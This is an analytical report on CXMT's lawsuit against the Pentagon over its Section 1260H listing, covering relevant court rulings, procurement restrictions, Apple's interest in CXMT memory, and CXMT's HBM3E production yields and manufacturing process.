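Substantial evidence means enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion. Judge Garcia (2026) wrote that this threshold is "not high" in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, the federal appeals court's ruling on the drone maker DJI. The court will uphold a finding even if it might have reached a different one itself.

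The judge also has to rely on the administrative record as it stood when the Pentagon made its decision. Under the Supreme Court's *Chenery* decisions of the 1940s, the Pentagon cannot defend that decision in court with new reasons. CXMT generally cannot add new evidence either. But the information it sent the Pentagon before June should be in the record, and the judge can ask whether officials took it into account.

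American judges are "extremely deferential" to the government on national security and foreign affairs. The Pentagon benefited from that deference on 25 September 2026, when the appeals court rejected a challenge by the American AI company Anthropic to a supply-chain designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Earlier in that case, the court had said it would not lightly override the Pentagon's judgement during an active military conflict. But the Anthropic case was about a different law from Section 1260H, which sets specific criteria for listing a company and requires a published justification. Those requirements give a judge more to check.

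These are the main rulings on Chinese companies:

| Company | Court and date | Main ground for listing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi (phones) | District court, 12 March 2021 | Affiliation, under the older Section 1237 | Listing suspended |
| Luokung (digital maps) | District court, 5 May 2021 | Affiliation, under Section 1237 | Listing suspended |
| WuXi AppTec (drug research) | District court, 7 August 2026 | State ties | Listing suspended |
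| DJI (drones) | Appeals court, 14 August 2026 | Military-civil fusion | Mixed: one finding sent back |
| Hesai (lidar) | Appeals court, 18 August 2026 | Military-civil fusion | Due process violated, but listing left in place |

The judge in CXMT's case must follow the appeals court's rulings. Judges usually also take the reasoning of their district court colleagues seriously, though they don't have to follow it. WuXi's case is the closest to CXMT's because it involves the same route and the same version of the law.

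### How good the evidence has to be

The Pentagon listed WuXi AppTec, which does laboratory work and manufacturing for drug companies, as indirectly owned by SASAC and indirectly affiliated with both SASTIND, the defence-industry regulator, and the PLA. In *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), Chief Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia concluded that all three findings were probably based on misread sources.

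The ownership finding came from a mistake about a percentage. In 2019, WuXi shares made up 5.32% of the portfolio of an investment fund belonging to AVIC, a state-owned aircraft maker, but an internal Pentagon report said that the fund held 5.32% of WuXi. WuXi calculated that a stake that size would have been worth about $850 million, more than 40 times the fund's total assets. It estimated that the fund had held about $200,000 of WuXi shares, or 0.001% of the company. Boasberg did not need to adopt WuXi's figures to see the error.

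As evidence for the SASTIND finding, the Pentagon cited five sets of drug studies that it said WuXi had conducted with universities SASTIND supervises. It relied on a table of approvals from China's science ministry. The table listed other organisations, mostly global drug companies, as the applicants, and named WuXi or its subsidiaries only as a "third-party laboratory". It showed no partnership between WuXi and the universities. The PLA finding depended on one more entry in the same table, for a study at a military hospital. The Danish company Novo Nordisk had applied for that approval, and a WuXi subsidiary was one of the outside laboratories.

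Xiaomi's case in 2021 had gone similarly. The Pentagon had relied largely on the company's investments in 5G and AI and on a state award to its founder, Lei Jun. Judge Rudolph Contreras found this evidence too weak and also criticised mistakes in the Pentagon's reasoning. Two months later he suspended Luokung's listing as well.

DJI's case shows that little evidence can be enough to support a listing if the Pentagon reads it correctly. The Pentagon based its finding that DJI was receiving state help on the company's title of National Enterprise Technology Center, which 1,636 companies held. A news article said that such centres enjoy tax breaks, subsidies and other benefits. DJI replied that the article showed only that it was eligible for them. The appeals court thought it reasonable to infer that DJI received them, and did not accept the denial by the company's lawyers as contrary evidence.

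CXMT therefore cannot count on winning just because the Pentagon has only a few documents. One reliable document showing a substantial relationship with MIIT might be enough to support the listing. But if the Pentagon has mistaken someone else's research project or shareholding for CXMT's, as it did with WuXi, a court could reject the finding.

### What "affiliated with" means

The 2021 rulings help CXMT less than their results suggest. Section 1237 did not define "affiliated with", and Contreras read it roughly as business law does, to mean effective control or common ownership. The current definition, "in close formal or informal association", is wider, so CXMT could still qualify as affiliated even though it has no controlling shareholder.

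Boasberg's ruling is more useful to CXMT because he doubted whether the law covers "indirect affiliation". The statute covers companies that a state body "directly or indirectly" owns or controls, and separately lists companies "affiliated with" such a body. Boasberg thought the words "directly or indirectly" most naturally applied only to ownership and control. He did not decide the question because the Pentagon's evidence was insufficient either way.

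If CXMT's judge adopts that reading, the findings of indirect affiliation with SASAC and MIIT could be struck down, but the finding of *direct* affiliation with MIIT would remain. In WuXi's case, the government argued that each finding was enough by itself to justify the listing, so WuXi had to show that all of them were probably unsound. CXMT will probably have to do the same, which makes the direct link to MIIT the most important part of the case.

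It is still unclear what counts as a "close" relationship. Boasberg said that WuXi's laboratory work might count towards affiliation, but that the Pentagon first had to describe the relationship accurately and explain why it was close. He noted that the same table listed the University of Michigan as the applicant for a study at a hospital affiliated with one of the universities, and wrote that the Pentagon's logic could make Michigan a Chinese military company too.

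CXMT could likewise argue that foreign chipmakers have routine dealings with MIIT. Samsung, for example, has a large memory factory in Xi'an and presumably deals with Chinese industrial authorities too. CXMT would differ from these companies if it ran a joint project with the ministry or if the ministry had a role in its decisions.

The meaning of "close" is a legal question, and judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). They can still defer to the Pentagon's assessment of the facts, so CXMT would do better to argue that the Pentagon used the wrong test than to ask the judge to reweigh the company's contacts with MIIT.

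CXMT's state shareholders raise a related problem. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2025), a judge on the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia read the law's ownership test to require some control over the company, not just shares in it. CXMT could argue that the Pentagon should not be able to avoid this requirement by calling a minority stake an "affiliation." But Congress listed affiliation separately, and a large shareholding can be part of a close association even without control. A judge could reasonably accept the shares as evidence of affiliation but want further evidence.

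### Missing and secret reasons

DJI won the part of its appeal that concerned a blacked-out section of the Pentagon's report. The section covered how DJI "contributes" to China's defence industry, but nobody outside the government could read more than its heading. The district court upheld the finding anyway, using evidence from other parts of the report and arguments from the government's lawyers. The appeals court held that this broke the *Chenery* rule and sent the issue back so that the district judge could read the secret explanation and decide whether it was good enough.

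The same problem could arise with CXMT's ties to MIIT. Since December 2024, Section 1260H has expressly allowed the government to show a judge classified evidence without showing it to the company. If the passage on MIIT is secret, the judge would have to read it, because guessing the Pentagon's reasons from the rest of the file would repeat the mistake in DJI's case. Garcia left the district judge to decide whether DJI or its lawyers should get some access.

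Secret evidence could therefore justify a finding that looks weak in public. The government did not say it had any against WuXi, and this was one of Boasberg's reasons for suspending that listing, which was based on web posts and a Chinese government table. The file on CXMT may also consist mostly of public documents, since company reports often include state grants and shareholdings.

Under the *Chenery* rule, government lawyers could defend CXMT's listing with the argument about military applications that they made against YMTC, but only if the Pentagon relied on that argument in its June decision.

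The February notice gives CXMT a better argument about inconsistent treatment than DJI had. DJI complained that the Pentagon had not listed Nokia Bell, Volkswagen or Nissan, which DJI said held the same Chinese title. The court rejected this partly because the Pentagon had never considered those companies. But the Pentagon had considered CXMT, and determined in February that it should come off the list. A judge can ask the Pentagon to explain that reversal without requiring it to investigate the whole chip industry.

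WuXi's February and June entries gave the same one-sentence justification, but the internal report behind the June listing was dated 29 May. If the Pentagon prepared a report on CXMT at about the same time, it did so more than three months after deciding to remove the company. That report might contain evidence that officials had missed in February. If it cites only old evidence and omits the earlier decision, CXMT's claim that the Pentagon acted arbitrarily becomes much stronger.

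### The right to reply before a listing

The appeals court rejected DJI's due process claim on 14 August and accepted Hesai's four days later. Garcia wrote both opinions. DJI and Hesai made different arguments, so DJI's defeat does little to weaken CXMT's case.

To have a right to a fair procedure, a company must first show that the listing took away something the Constitution protects. Damage to its reputation is not enough unless the company also shows that the government automatically excluded it from some public contracts or that the listing largely shut it out of its line of business. DJI argued only that it had been shut out of its business, and the court held that it had forfeited the argument about automatic exclusion by failing to make it properly. DJI had lost customers but was still the market leader, and one expert testified that it held 90% of the world consumer drone market.

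Hesai did make that argument, and won. Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, compared Hesai's position to a 1971 Supreme Court case in which a police chief had posted notices forbidding a town's liquor shops to sell alcohol to a named woman. The notices damaged her reputation and took away a right that other people had. A 1260H listing has the same two effects, and Hesai did not have to name a particular contract it wanted.

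The court required the Pentagon to warn Hesai before relisting it, applying rules it had developed for foreign groups that the State Department designates as terrorist organisations. It accepted that an urgent security need might justify delaying the warning, but the Pentagon had to give specific reasons. The Pentagon said that companies might use the time to hide their ties to foreign governments. The court was not persuaded, partly because Hesai was already on the list and knew of the Pentagon's interest.

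The government also argued that the missing warning made no difference, because Hesai had not said what evidence it would have sent. The court rejected this too, because Hesai had no chance to answer the evidence the Pentagon was using and the Pentagon had added new grounds when it relisted the company.

CXMT is in much the same position. It too was already on the list, and the grounds for its listing also seem to have changed. The Pentagon relisted CXMT ten weeks before the Hesai ruling and so may not have followed the procedure the court now requires. WuXi did not see the internal report on its listing until after it sued. The appeals court remarked that the June list might have repeated the failure in Hesai's case.

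The information CXMT sent the Pentagon might not solve this problem for the government. In one of the terrorism cases behind the Hesai ruling, the court held that letting an Iranian opposition group submit evidence was not enough, because the group could not see and answer the unclassified material the State Department was collecting.

CXMT says it makes its chips "not for military use", so government lawyers might argue that it has no real interest in Pentagon contracts. The Hesai ruling left open what would happen if a company had disavowed any interest in the contracts and aid it was excluded from. This argument seems weak, because the Pentagon buys ordinary computers and the listing also affects support from civilian departments. CXMT should still avoid saying it would never want such business.

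CXMT's small presence in the United States could be a bigger problem. In *32 County Sovereignty Committee v. Department of State* (2002), the appeals court refused due process protection to foreign groups that had not shown property or a presence in the country. Hesai sued together with an American subsidiary, and CXMT may have to show comparable connections. But the Pentagon could hardly deny that CXMT has any, since the listing depends on the company operating in the United States.

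Even a clear win on this claim might not get CXMT off the list. The appeals court sent Hesai's case back but left the company's 2024 listing in place, citing the court's practice in national security cases. The Pentagon has to give Hesai the evidence and consider its reply, and can then list the company again.

### Getting the listing suspended

A preliminary injunction would give CXMT faster relief. WuXi sued on 11 June, asked for an injunction on 29 June and won it on 7 August, less than two months after suing. DJI waited 22 months from its lawsuit to the appeals court's ruling, and Hesai waited 27.

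To get an injunction, a company has to show that it will probably win, that it will suffer harm that a later victory cannot repair, and that suspending the decision is fair and in the public interest. WuXi had detailed evidence of harm. About 70% of its 2025 revenue came from American customers, and some had cancelled or paused projects within weeks of the listing. The government argued that the losses were small compared with WuXi's $6.7 billion in annual revenue. Boasberg held that a company does not always have to lose a large percentage of its sales to show such harm, especially when its losses are still growing. WuXi also could not expect to recover the money, because the government is generally immune from such claims.

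CXMT would have more trouble than WuXi meeting this test. WuXi was losing existing customers in the United States, a market CXMT still hopes to enter. CXMT's reassuring statement to its investors would also count against it. A drug company that moves a project away from WuXi may have to repeat tests and make new regulatory filings before it can return. Computer makers also have to test new memory, but they could probably return to CXMT more easily because its chips follow common standards. CXMT would need evidence of particular lost orders, or of buyers who had signed long contracts with its competitors because of the listing.

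Alibaba won narrower relief in July 2026, when it obtained a temporary reprieve from a lobbying restriction, according to *CXMT joins growing list of Chinese tech firms suing US Pentagon*. The law bars the Pentagon from contracting with companies whose lobbyists also represent a listed company, which gives lobbyists a strong reason to drop listed clients. The reprieve is not a ruling that Alibaba's listing was unlawful.

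The Pentagon eventually removed WuXi from the list. It did so to comply with the court's injunction, according to a company statement quoted in Yicai Global's *US DOD Removes WuXi AppTec From 'Chinese Military Company' List* (2026). A Federal Register notice published on 9 November described the removal as "without prejudice to relisting", as Zhang (2026) reported in *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order*. The Pentagon had complied without conceding that WuXi did not belong on the list. Boasberg had also left the Pentagon free to relist the company if it described the evidence accurately and explained why that evidence met the law's criteria.

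### When a new list replaces the old one

The Pentagon has to update the list at least once a year, while a lawsuit can take more than two years. The Pentagon can also replace a listing during a lawsuit. In October 2024 it cancelled Hesai's original listing and immediately relisted the company with additional reasons and evidence, so Hesai had to amend its complaint to challenge the new decision.

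A new list can raise the question of whether a case is moot, meaning the court can no longer give the company any useful relief. The June 2026 list came out while DJI's and Hesai's appeals were pending, and it contained new reasons for listing both companies. The appeals court went ahead with both appeals anyway. In DJI's case, it said that the older listing might still be harming the company's reputation and that the Pentagon might repeat the conduct DJI was challenging.

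This protection is limited because the Pentagon had not argued that the cases were moot, and the court left room for it to do so later with better evidence. It therefore makes sense for CXMT to challenge both of its listings, as it appears to be doing. But the next update is due by June 2027, and the Pentagon could then give new grounds, perhaps including military-civil fusion. CXMT would probably have to add that decision to its case, because defeating only the June 2026 reasons might not get it off the new list.

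YMTC's lawsuit may show how a court handles these problems for another memory maker. Caixin Global's *Chinese Flash Memory Maker YMTC Sues US Defense Department Over Military Designation* (2025) reports that the Pentagon gave YMTC no warning or chance to respond before either of its first two listings. If that is right, the Hesai ruling should help YMTC. The latest step in Law360's *Yangtze Memory Technologies Company, Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026) is the government's May filing, and there is no sign of a ruling. That filing came before the June list gave new reasons for YMTC's listing.

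A ruling in YMTC's favor would especially help CXMT if it dealt with MIIT or the withdrawn February notice. A ruling about SASAC's indirect ownership of YMTC would help less, because the Pentagon has made no such finding about CXMT.

### The evidence that would decide the case

CXMT will probably win its due process claim if it can show enough of a connection to the United States, unless the Pentagon gave it the unclassified evidence and time to respond before June. The letters between CXMT and the Pentagon should show whether it did. A general request for information would not be enough notice, but a letter setting out the evidence on MIIT and SASAC might be.

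The claim that the Pentagon lacked evidence depends on what the department's internal report contains. The government would be in a good position if the report cited, for example, a current research contract between CXMT and MIIT, or showed that the ministry helped direct the company's projects. The government would also have to explain why the relationship was close. CXMT's own documents could hurt its case if they described support from the ministry, because the company could not easily dismiss them as rumours.

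CXMT would have a much stronger case if the report relied only on ordinary regulation, or on shares held by Hefei and Anhui without properly connecting those shares to the national SASAC. It could also win if the Pentagon had confused a state fund's investment with MIIT's own involvement. The national chip fund does own a stake in CXMT, but the Pentagon would still have to show what role MIIT plays in the fund and why that role creates a close association with CXMT.

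The documents behind the February decision could matter almost as much. A memo concluding that CXMT's ties to MIIT were too weak would badly damage the Pentagon's case if the June report used the same evidence. If the February decision dealt only with the old "military grade" argument, the Pentagon could say it had since examined a different question under the amended law, but it would still need to show that it did so before relisting the company.

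On the public evidence, the most likely good result for CXMT is that the court orders the Pentagon to reconsider, possibly with the company still listed in the meantime. A ruling that cancels the listing is less likely, but it would become realistic if the file on MIIT turned out to be as careless as the one on WuXi.

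## What the listing restricts, and what a court win would change

American companies can still buy CXMT's memory despite the designation, which has legal effects only because other laws refer to the 1260H list. Most of those laws limit what the Pentagon can buy. A win in court should free CXMT from these limits, but it would not affect Section 5949 of the defence law for 2023, which names CXMT and, from December 2027, bans federal purchases of products containing its chips.

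### Restrictions tied to the list

Just after CXMT's designation in January 2025, the law firm Crowell & Moring described the 1260H list as primarily a "name and shame" list in a client note, *New Year, Updated List* (2025). The firm expected Congress to attach further restrictions, and Congress did. According to *Department of War Updates Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (Kobes, Townsend and colleagues, 2026), the defence law for 2026 added limits on buying AI products, 3D printers, computers and biotechnology from listed companies. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) CXMT sells none of these, so the restriction that matters most to it is Section 805 of the defence law for 2024.

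Since 30 June 2026, Section 805 has barred the Pentagon from signing, renewing or extending a contract with a listed company or any company it controls. From 30 June 2027, the Pentagon also may not sign contracts with anyone else for goods or services that "include" a listed company's goods or services. The Department of War's *NDAA Section 805 Inquiries*, a help page for contractors, calls these the "direct" and "indirect" bans.

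Both bans have a large exception for components, according to the text of the law reproduced in Wifcon's *Prohibition of the Department of Defense Procurement*. JD Supra's *Defense Contractors' Restrictions When Contracting with Chinese Companies* defines a component as anything supplied to the government as part of an end item or of another component. A CXMT chip soldered into a laptop is therefore exempt, but the indirect ban would cover a CXMT memory module that the Pentagon buys separately through a reseller.

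Lawyers disagree about how much this exception narrows the indirect ban. Crowell & Moring (2024) called it significant because it limits the ban to cases where the listed company's product is itself the end product. Inside Government Contracts' *What the Updated 1260H List Means for Biotechnology Procurement* (2026) gives much the same interpretation. But Kobes and colleagues at the law firm Holland & Knight think it is unsettled how far down the supply chain the ban will reach, and advise contractors to check their suppliers' suppliers. The Pentagon's help page also describes the indirect ban broadly, as covering goods "incorporating" those of listed companies, and does not mention components.

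The narrower reading fits the law better. The Pentagon's purchasing rule, *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40*, repeated the exception for the direct ban but left the paragraph for the indirect ban blank, so contractors did not yet know how officials would apply that ban.

Section 805 also spares contracts signed before each ban takes effect, and the Pentagon can grant waivers. Applicants must give a compelling reason and a plan for phasing out the listed company's products. Michael Cadenazzi, one of the officials CXMT is suing, warned contractors that asking for a waiver in 2027 would be "a painful process for everyone", according to Federal News Network's *DoD issues guidance as ban on Chinese companies takes effect* (2026). A waiver can last only until the Pentagon decides suitable suppliers exist outside China. Three non-Chinese suppliers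 already make most of the world's DRAM, so a contractor would have to argue that the shortage kept it from getting enough.

The rule against sharing a lobbyist with a listed company also took effect on 30 June 2026. A company can lose Pentagon contracts even if only its parent or a subsidiary uses the lobbyist. A contractor is protected if it made reasonable inquiries first, but Covington's *Regulations Issued for New Restrictions on Defense Contractors Retaining Outside Consultants* (2026) notes that the Pentagon gave no guidance on this protection. The temporary waiver Alibaba received in July covered only the company and its American arm, according to AFACPO's *Class Deviation 2026-O0025, Revision 2* (2026), so the rule still applies to CXMT's lobbyists.

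Civilian agencies also use the list, mostly through policy. DLA Piper reports that the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health restrict listed companies through their research-security rules, and that the Federal Communications Commission often cites the list when deciding whether to approve electronic equipment. In 2023, the Pentagon told universities that it might require them to take precautions before it funded their research if they or their researchers had ties to listed companies. This probably has little effect on CXMT today, but it would discourage an American university from working with the company.

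### Investors, banks and suppliers

The 1260H list does not bar Americans from buying CXMT's shares. Investors worry about a separate Treasury list of companies in China's "military-industrial complex", which bars Americans from trading their securities. Morrison Foerster says a 1260H designation raises the risk of being added to the Treasury list. If CXMT were added, Americans who already owned its shares could keep them but could not sell them without the government's permission. This risk became much more concrete in July 2026, when CXMT's shares began trading.

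Before 2025, Congress debated but did not pass stricter proposals to freeze the assets of companies on the 1260H list and keep their securities off American exchanges.

No law requires a bank to refuse CXMT's business because of the listing. But most vendors of compliance-screening software include the 1260H list in their standard packages, according to Crowell & Moring. So a payment or order involving CXMT can set off an alert that someone has to investigate before the transaction goes ahead. A small customer may choose another supplier, if one is available, to avoid this.

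Companies that supply CXMT have a firmer duty under US export rules: they must treat the listing as a warning that CXMT may be a military user, and investigate before sending it anything those rules cover. Kobes and colleagues point out that this can also affect customers, because a company that orders a custom part may have to send the manufacturer technical specifications. Buying CXMT's standard memory is therefore legally simpler than asking it to design something new.

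### The law that names CXMT

Section 5949 covers chips from three named Chinese companies, CXMT, YMTC and the chip manufacturer SMIC. It also covers their subsidiaries, affiliates and successors, and products that contain their chips, according to *FAR Council Proposes Rule to Ban Purchases of Certain Semiconductor Products*. From 23 December 2027, executive agencies may not buy such products. Unlike Section 805, this ban applies to chips inside other companies' equipment, where nearly all DRAM ends up.

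The FAR Council, which writes the US government's purchasing rules, proposed the details of the ban in February 2026. Its *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026) would apply the ban to off-the-shelf goods and even to the smallest purchases, such as a single laptop. Commercial products with no alternative source would be exempt until 23 December 2028. Agencies could keep the equipment they already had and continue buying spare parts for it.

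Sellers would have to do most of the checking. Before bidding for a contract, a company would have to make a reasonable effort to find out who made the chips in its products and certify that none came from a banned source. If it later discovered a banned chip, it would have 72 hours to report it. The council chose that deadline, although the law allows up to 60 days. A company that promptly reported a banned chip in a product made by someone else would not face civil liability.

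The ban covers sales to the government, so a federal contractor could apparently still use CXMT memory in its own offices or in products for other customers. Blank Rome's *FY 2023 NDAA Muddies the Water* reads the law's text this way, but warns that a statement published with the bill suggests the ban also covers contractors' own use.

Crowell & Moring describes the Section 5949 ban as separate from the restrictions tied to the 1260H list, so the ban would stay in force even if CXMT won a complete victory over the Pentagon. Published accounts of CXMT's lawsuit mention no challenge to Section 5949. CXMT would need Congress to change the law, or agencies to grant waivers case by case, to get relief from the ban.

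### One laptop, three buyers

Suppose an American computer maker that is not on the 1260H list wants to put standard CXMT memory chips in a laptop.

It can sell the laptop to consumers now and after 2027. TechSpot described CXMT as "banned in the US", but no such ban exists.

It can also sell the laptop to the Pentagon for now, because the direct ban covers only contracts with CXMT itself. The sale should still be lawful after 30 June 2027, because the memory is a component, though a cautious company would want to see the Pentagon's rule first. Section 5949 bans the sale from 23 December 2027. The exemption for products with no alternative would be hard to use, since other laptops contain Korean or American memory.

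Section 805 does not apply to other federal agencies. The maker could sell the laptop to the Department of Agriculture, for example, until Section 5949 takes effect.

| Buyer of the laptop | Before 30 June 2027 | 30 June to 22 December 2027 | From 23 December 2027 | Legal effect of removing CXMT from the 1260H list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful | None |
| Pentagon | Lawful | Probably lawful | Banned, with narrow exceptions | Ends the doubt about the second half of 2027 |
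| Other federal agency | Lawful | Lawful | Banned, with narrow exceptions | None |

A court win would therefore change the legal position of only one of these laptops, and for less than six months. CXMT might not win in time. If its case took as long as DJI's, the appeals court would rule in mid-2028.

Computer companies often use memory from several suppliers in the same model, because the chips are interchangeable. From December 2027, a company that sells to both consumers and the government would have to make sure that no CXMT chip reached a government order. Kobes and colleagues warn that supplying banned goods to the Pentagon can lead to claims under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. Some companies may decide that cheaper memory is not worth the trouble. Section 5949 would give them this reason to avoid CXMT even if it were off the 1260H list.

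### The memory shortage and Apple

American companies are interested in CXMT because memory has become expensive. TNW reported that prices rose fourfold in nine months because the three dominant makers were using more of their factories to supply AI data centres.

Apple is the best-documented case. *Apple Lobbies Trump for Approval to Buy Chips from Blacklisted Chinese Supplier* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in June that the company was seeking US approval to buy CXMT's memory. By early July, Apple was testing the chips for devices sold in China while lobbying for permission to use them more widely, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Apple starts testing China's CXMT memory chips* (Constantin, 2026). Using the chips only in devices sold in China would also keep them out of US government purchases.

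In late July, iClarified's *Apple and Micron Clash Before Trump Over Blacklisted Chinese Memory Chips* (2026) reported that Micron had urged the Trump administration to reject Apple's plan to buy Chinese memory chips. Micron is the only large American DRAM maker and would face a new competitor for one of the industry's biggest customers. In August, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the administration opposed the purchases. But according to Stanciuc's *Why the US cannot stop Apple buying Chinese memory chips* (2026), no rule stops Apple from buying the chips off the shelf.

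None of these reports says that Apple has placed an order. Price may be an obstacle as well as politics, since Notebookcheck mentions reports that Apple could not get preferential prices from CXMT. Interest from other American companies is less well documented. For example, the large PC makers said to be talking to CXMT in February were not named.

### What CXMT stands to gain

Notebookcheck sees the lawsuit as mainly about reputation, because CXMT's commercial sales continue either way. Most of the evidence on its current business supports this. CXMT has no known Pentagon contracts to lose, and it told its investors that the listing would not materially affect its operations. In a shortage it can also sell its memory elsewhere, and it is not desperate enough for American orders to need to offer Apple a discount.

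Even if a court removed CXMT from the 1260H list, the Pentagon might still refuse to contract with it directly. The Pentagon's purchasing rule defines a "Chinese military company" more broadly than the list does, and one part of the definition can be read to include any company "affiliated with" an element of the Chinese government. CXMT would have a good counterargument, because Section 805 itself covers only listed companies and the companies they control.

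WuXi AppTec had much more to gain from its lawsuit than CXMT does. Ropes & Gray (2026) expected WuXi's injunction to have significant near-term effects on its commercial relationships, partly because its 1260H listing was very likely to lead to a second ban, under a biotechnology law that covers all federal agencies and the work they fund. Getting off the list removed the most direct route to that ban. CXMT already faces a government-wide ban, which getting off the list would not lift.

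TechSpot instead presents the lawsuit as an attempt to win American customers, including by selling memory directly to consumers. That fits The Standard's report of the company's long-term hope of entering the US market. Some evidence, such as the PC makers' caution in February, also suggests that the label itself puts buyers off. Wccftech wrote then that CXMT's removal from the list opened a "massive window" for sales to manufacturers focused on the US market.

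The strongest evidence for this view is that Apple asked the government to approve purchases it could already make legally. This suggests that Apple worried more about the political consequences of buying from a "Chinese military company" than about the law. A court ruling against the designation would make such purchases easier to defend, but Micron and the administration could still object to American companies depending on Chinese memory.

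The lawsuit makes more sense as preparation for after the shortage. When memory is plentiful again, CXMT will have to compete for customers, and computer makers will have less reason to accept compliance checks and political trouble. By then, Congress may also have attached more restrictions to the 1260H list, as it has in each annual defence law since the one for 2024. CXMT can't know what those restrictions will be, so it has good reason to try to get off the list before they take effect.

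## What CXMT has produced, and why most of it fails

CXMT has made HBM3E that works well enough for Chinese chip designers to test, and it probably began making small amounts for sale in November 2026. According to the published estimates, 60% to 80% of its HBM3E fails. The memory that passes seems to be slower than SK Hynix's HBM3E. CXMT has not confirmed any of this.

### Who reported what

On 28 October, two months after The Information's report, Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) gave the first figures for yield, the share of units that meet specification. Two people put CXMT's yield at 20% to 30%, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. They said CXMT had begun developing HBM3E as early as 2024.

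Some details in the Reuters report came from only one of its two sources. One source said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 in testing. The other said customers had received two versions, a standard design and an updated one meant to raise the yield. Only one of them gave the schedule for limited production. The Information and Reuters may also have spoken to some of the same people. SK Hynix did not immediately comment on its own yield, so the 70% figure is also an outside estimate.

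CXMT did not respond to Reuters. Its silence is hard to interpret, because it is suing to get off a Pentagon list and has an obvious reason not to advertise memory for Chinese AI chips.

*中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%* (장, 2026), a Korean newspaper report that relied partly on the Chinese technology site MyDrivers, cites estimates that two investment banks published in early December. Morgan Stanley wrote that CXMT had started mass production in November at a yield of about 40%. Nomura had estimated a yield of about 25% after final testing.

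| Date (2026) | Who | Stage reported | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 August | The Information, two people | Small quantities, customers testing | Not given |
| 28 October | Reuters, two people | Samples sent, limited production within two months | 20% to 30% |
| 3 December | Nomura | Not given | About 25% after final testing |
| 5 December | Morgan Stanley | Mass production since November | About 40% |

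The two banks published two days apart, so progress at the factory can't explain the difference in their figures. They may have measured different things. Both would be right if 40% of stacks survived assembly and about five in eight of those passed the final test. Morgan Stanley may also have counted only the updated version. Nomura's figure matches what Reuters' sources said and is more clearly defined, so 40% looks like the optimistic end of the range.

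### Which stage CXMT has reached

Press reports use several terms for CXMT's output as if they meant the same thing. Samples are units that a manufacturer gives customers to test. The manufacturer can pick the best ones, so samples show that the design works but reveal little about the factory. Risk production is small-volume manufacturing before the process is fully proven, when the manufacturer accepts that it may have to discard much of the output. Limited production means making small amounts for sale. Mass production means making large, steady volumes at a predictable yield.

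The evidence is strongest that CXMT has produced samples, which fits both the August and October reports, and fairly good that it has begun risk production. The term "risk production" comes from outlets that covered The Information's report, including Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* and Notebookcheck's *China's CXMT makes important brakthrough to produce HBM3E memory chips*. The Information's own summary uses the words "in small quantities", but the term still fits because a factory that discards most of its output has not yet proven its process.

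Morgan Stanley's report is the best evidence so far that CXMT has started making HBM3E for sale. The bank called this mass production. But Downing (2026) wrote on 25 November, in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume yet. Both can be right if by mass production the bank meant the start of commercial production at any volume.

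The state of CXMT's factories also suggests that it is producing only small volumes of HBM. 장 reported that the company is spending 17.1 billion yuan on an HBM packaging plant in Shanghai, and that the opening had been delayed from mid-2026 to the end of the year. Until then, CXMT presumably has to stack its dies on a smaller line or pay another company to do it. The evidence therefore supports limited production at most.

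Downing also noted that Huawei is shipping its own HBM without naming the source. CXMT could be making some of the dies, but nobody has shown that it is.

Reports that CXMT is mass-producing HBM warrant caution because an earlier one was premature. In August 2024, TrendForce's *ChangXin Memory Technologies in China Has Reportedly Begun Mass Production of HBM2* (2024) relayed a claim that CXMT was mass-producing HBM2, a much older generation than HBM3E, about two years ahead of expectations. But in December, TrendForce (2024) relayed another report that customers were still receiving HBM2 samples and that low-volume production would begin by mid-2025.

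CXMT's HBM3 was also late. The company had aimed to launch it in the first half of 2026 but had still not placed orders for mass production after that year's Semicon China trade fair, according to Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*.

HBM3E, by contrast, is ahead of its reported schedule. When CXMT sent HBM3 samples to Huawei, Wccftech reported that the company planned to release HBM3E by 2027. Chen's *CXMT said to target 2026 HBM3E mass production* relayed a more optimistic forecast from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The date in that forecast now looks about right, though the volume does not. CXMT seems to have focused on HBM3E instead of building up HBM3 first.

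### How a stack is made

An HBM3E stack begins as DRAM. The factory builds memory circuits on a silicon wafer, much as it would for a phone or laptop, but leaves room on each die for thousands of vertical connections called through-silicon vias (TSVs). To make each TSV, manufacturers use a reactive gas to etch a narrow hole deep into the silicon, then line the hole with insulation and fill it with copper. A gap in the copper or the insulation can make the connection fail.

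At this point the copper columns end inside the wafer. Technicians fix the wafer to a rigid carrier and grind down its back until the copper is exposed. Grinding thins the wafer from about three-quarters of a millimetre to around a twentieth of a millimetre. Silicon that thin bends, and it can crack or warp. A warped die is hard to join to its neighbours.

The factory also adds tiny metal bumps, which will form the joints between dies. It tests the dies and cuts the wafer apart. Testing matters more for HBM than for ordinary memory because one undetected bad die can ruin every good die in its stack, whereas in a laptop module the manufacturer would lose only that die or have to replace the module.

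Stacking starts with the base die, which sits at the bottom and passes data between the memory above it and the processor. A machine places the first DRAM die on top, lines up the bumps to within a few thousandths of a millimetre, and joins the two dies with heat. The other DRAM dies go on the same way, usually eight or 12 in all. To make the joints, Samsung and Micron press each die onto a thin film and heat it, while SK Hynix melts all the solder in the stack at once and then fills the gaps with a liquid that hardens.

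The manufacturer then tests the finished stack at full speed and at high temperature. A stack that passes is called a "known good stacked die". TrendForce reported in December 2024 that CXMT had begun buying machines for this testing and for making TSVs in the third quarter of that year. CXMT has therefore had only about two years with this equipment.

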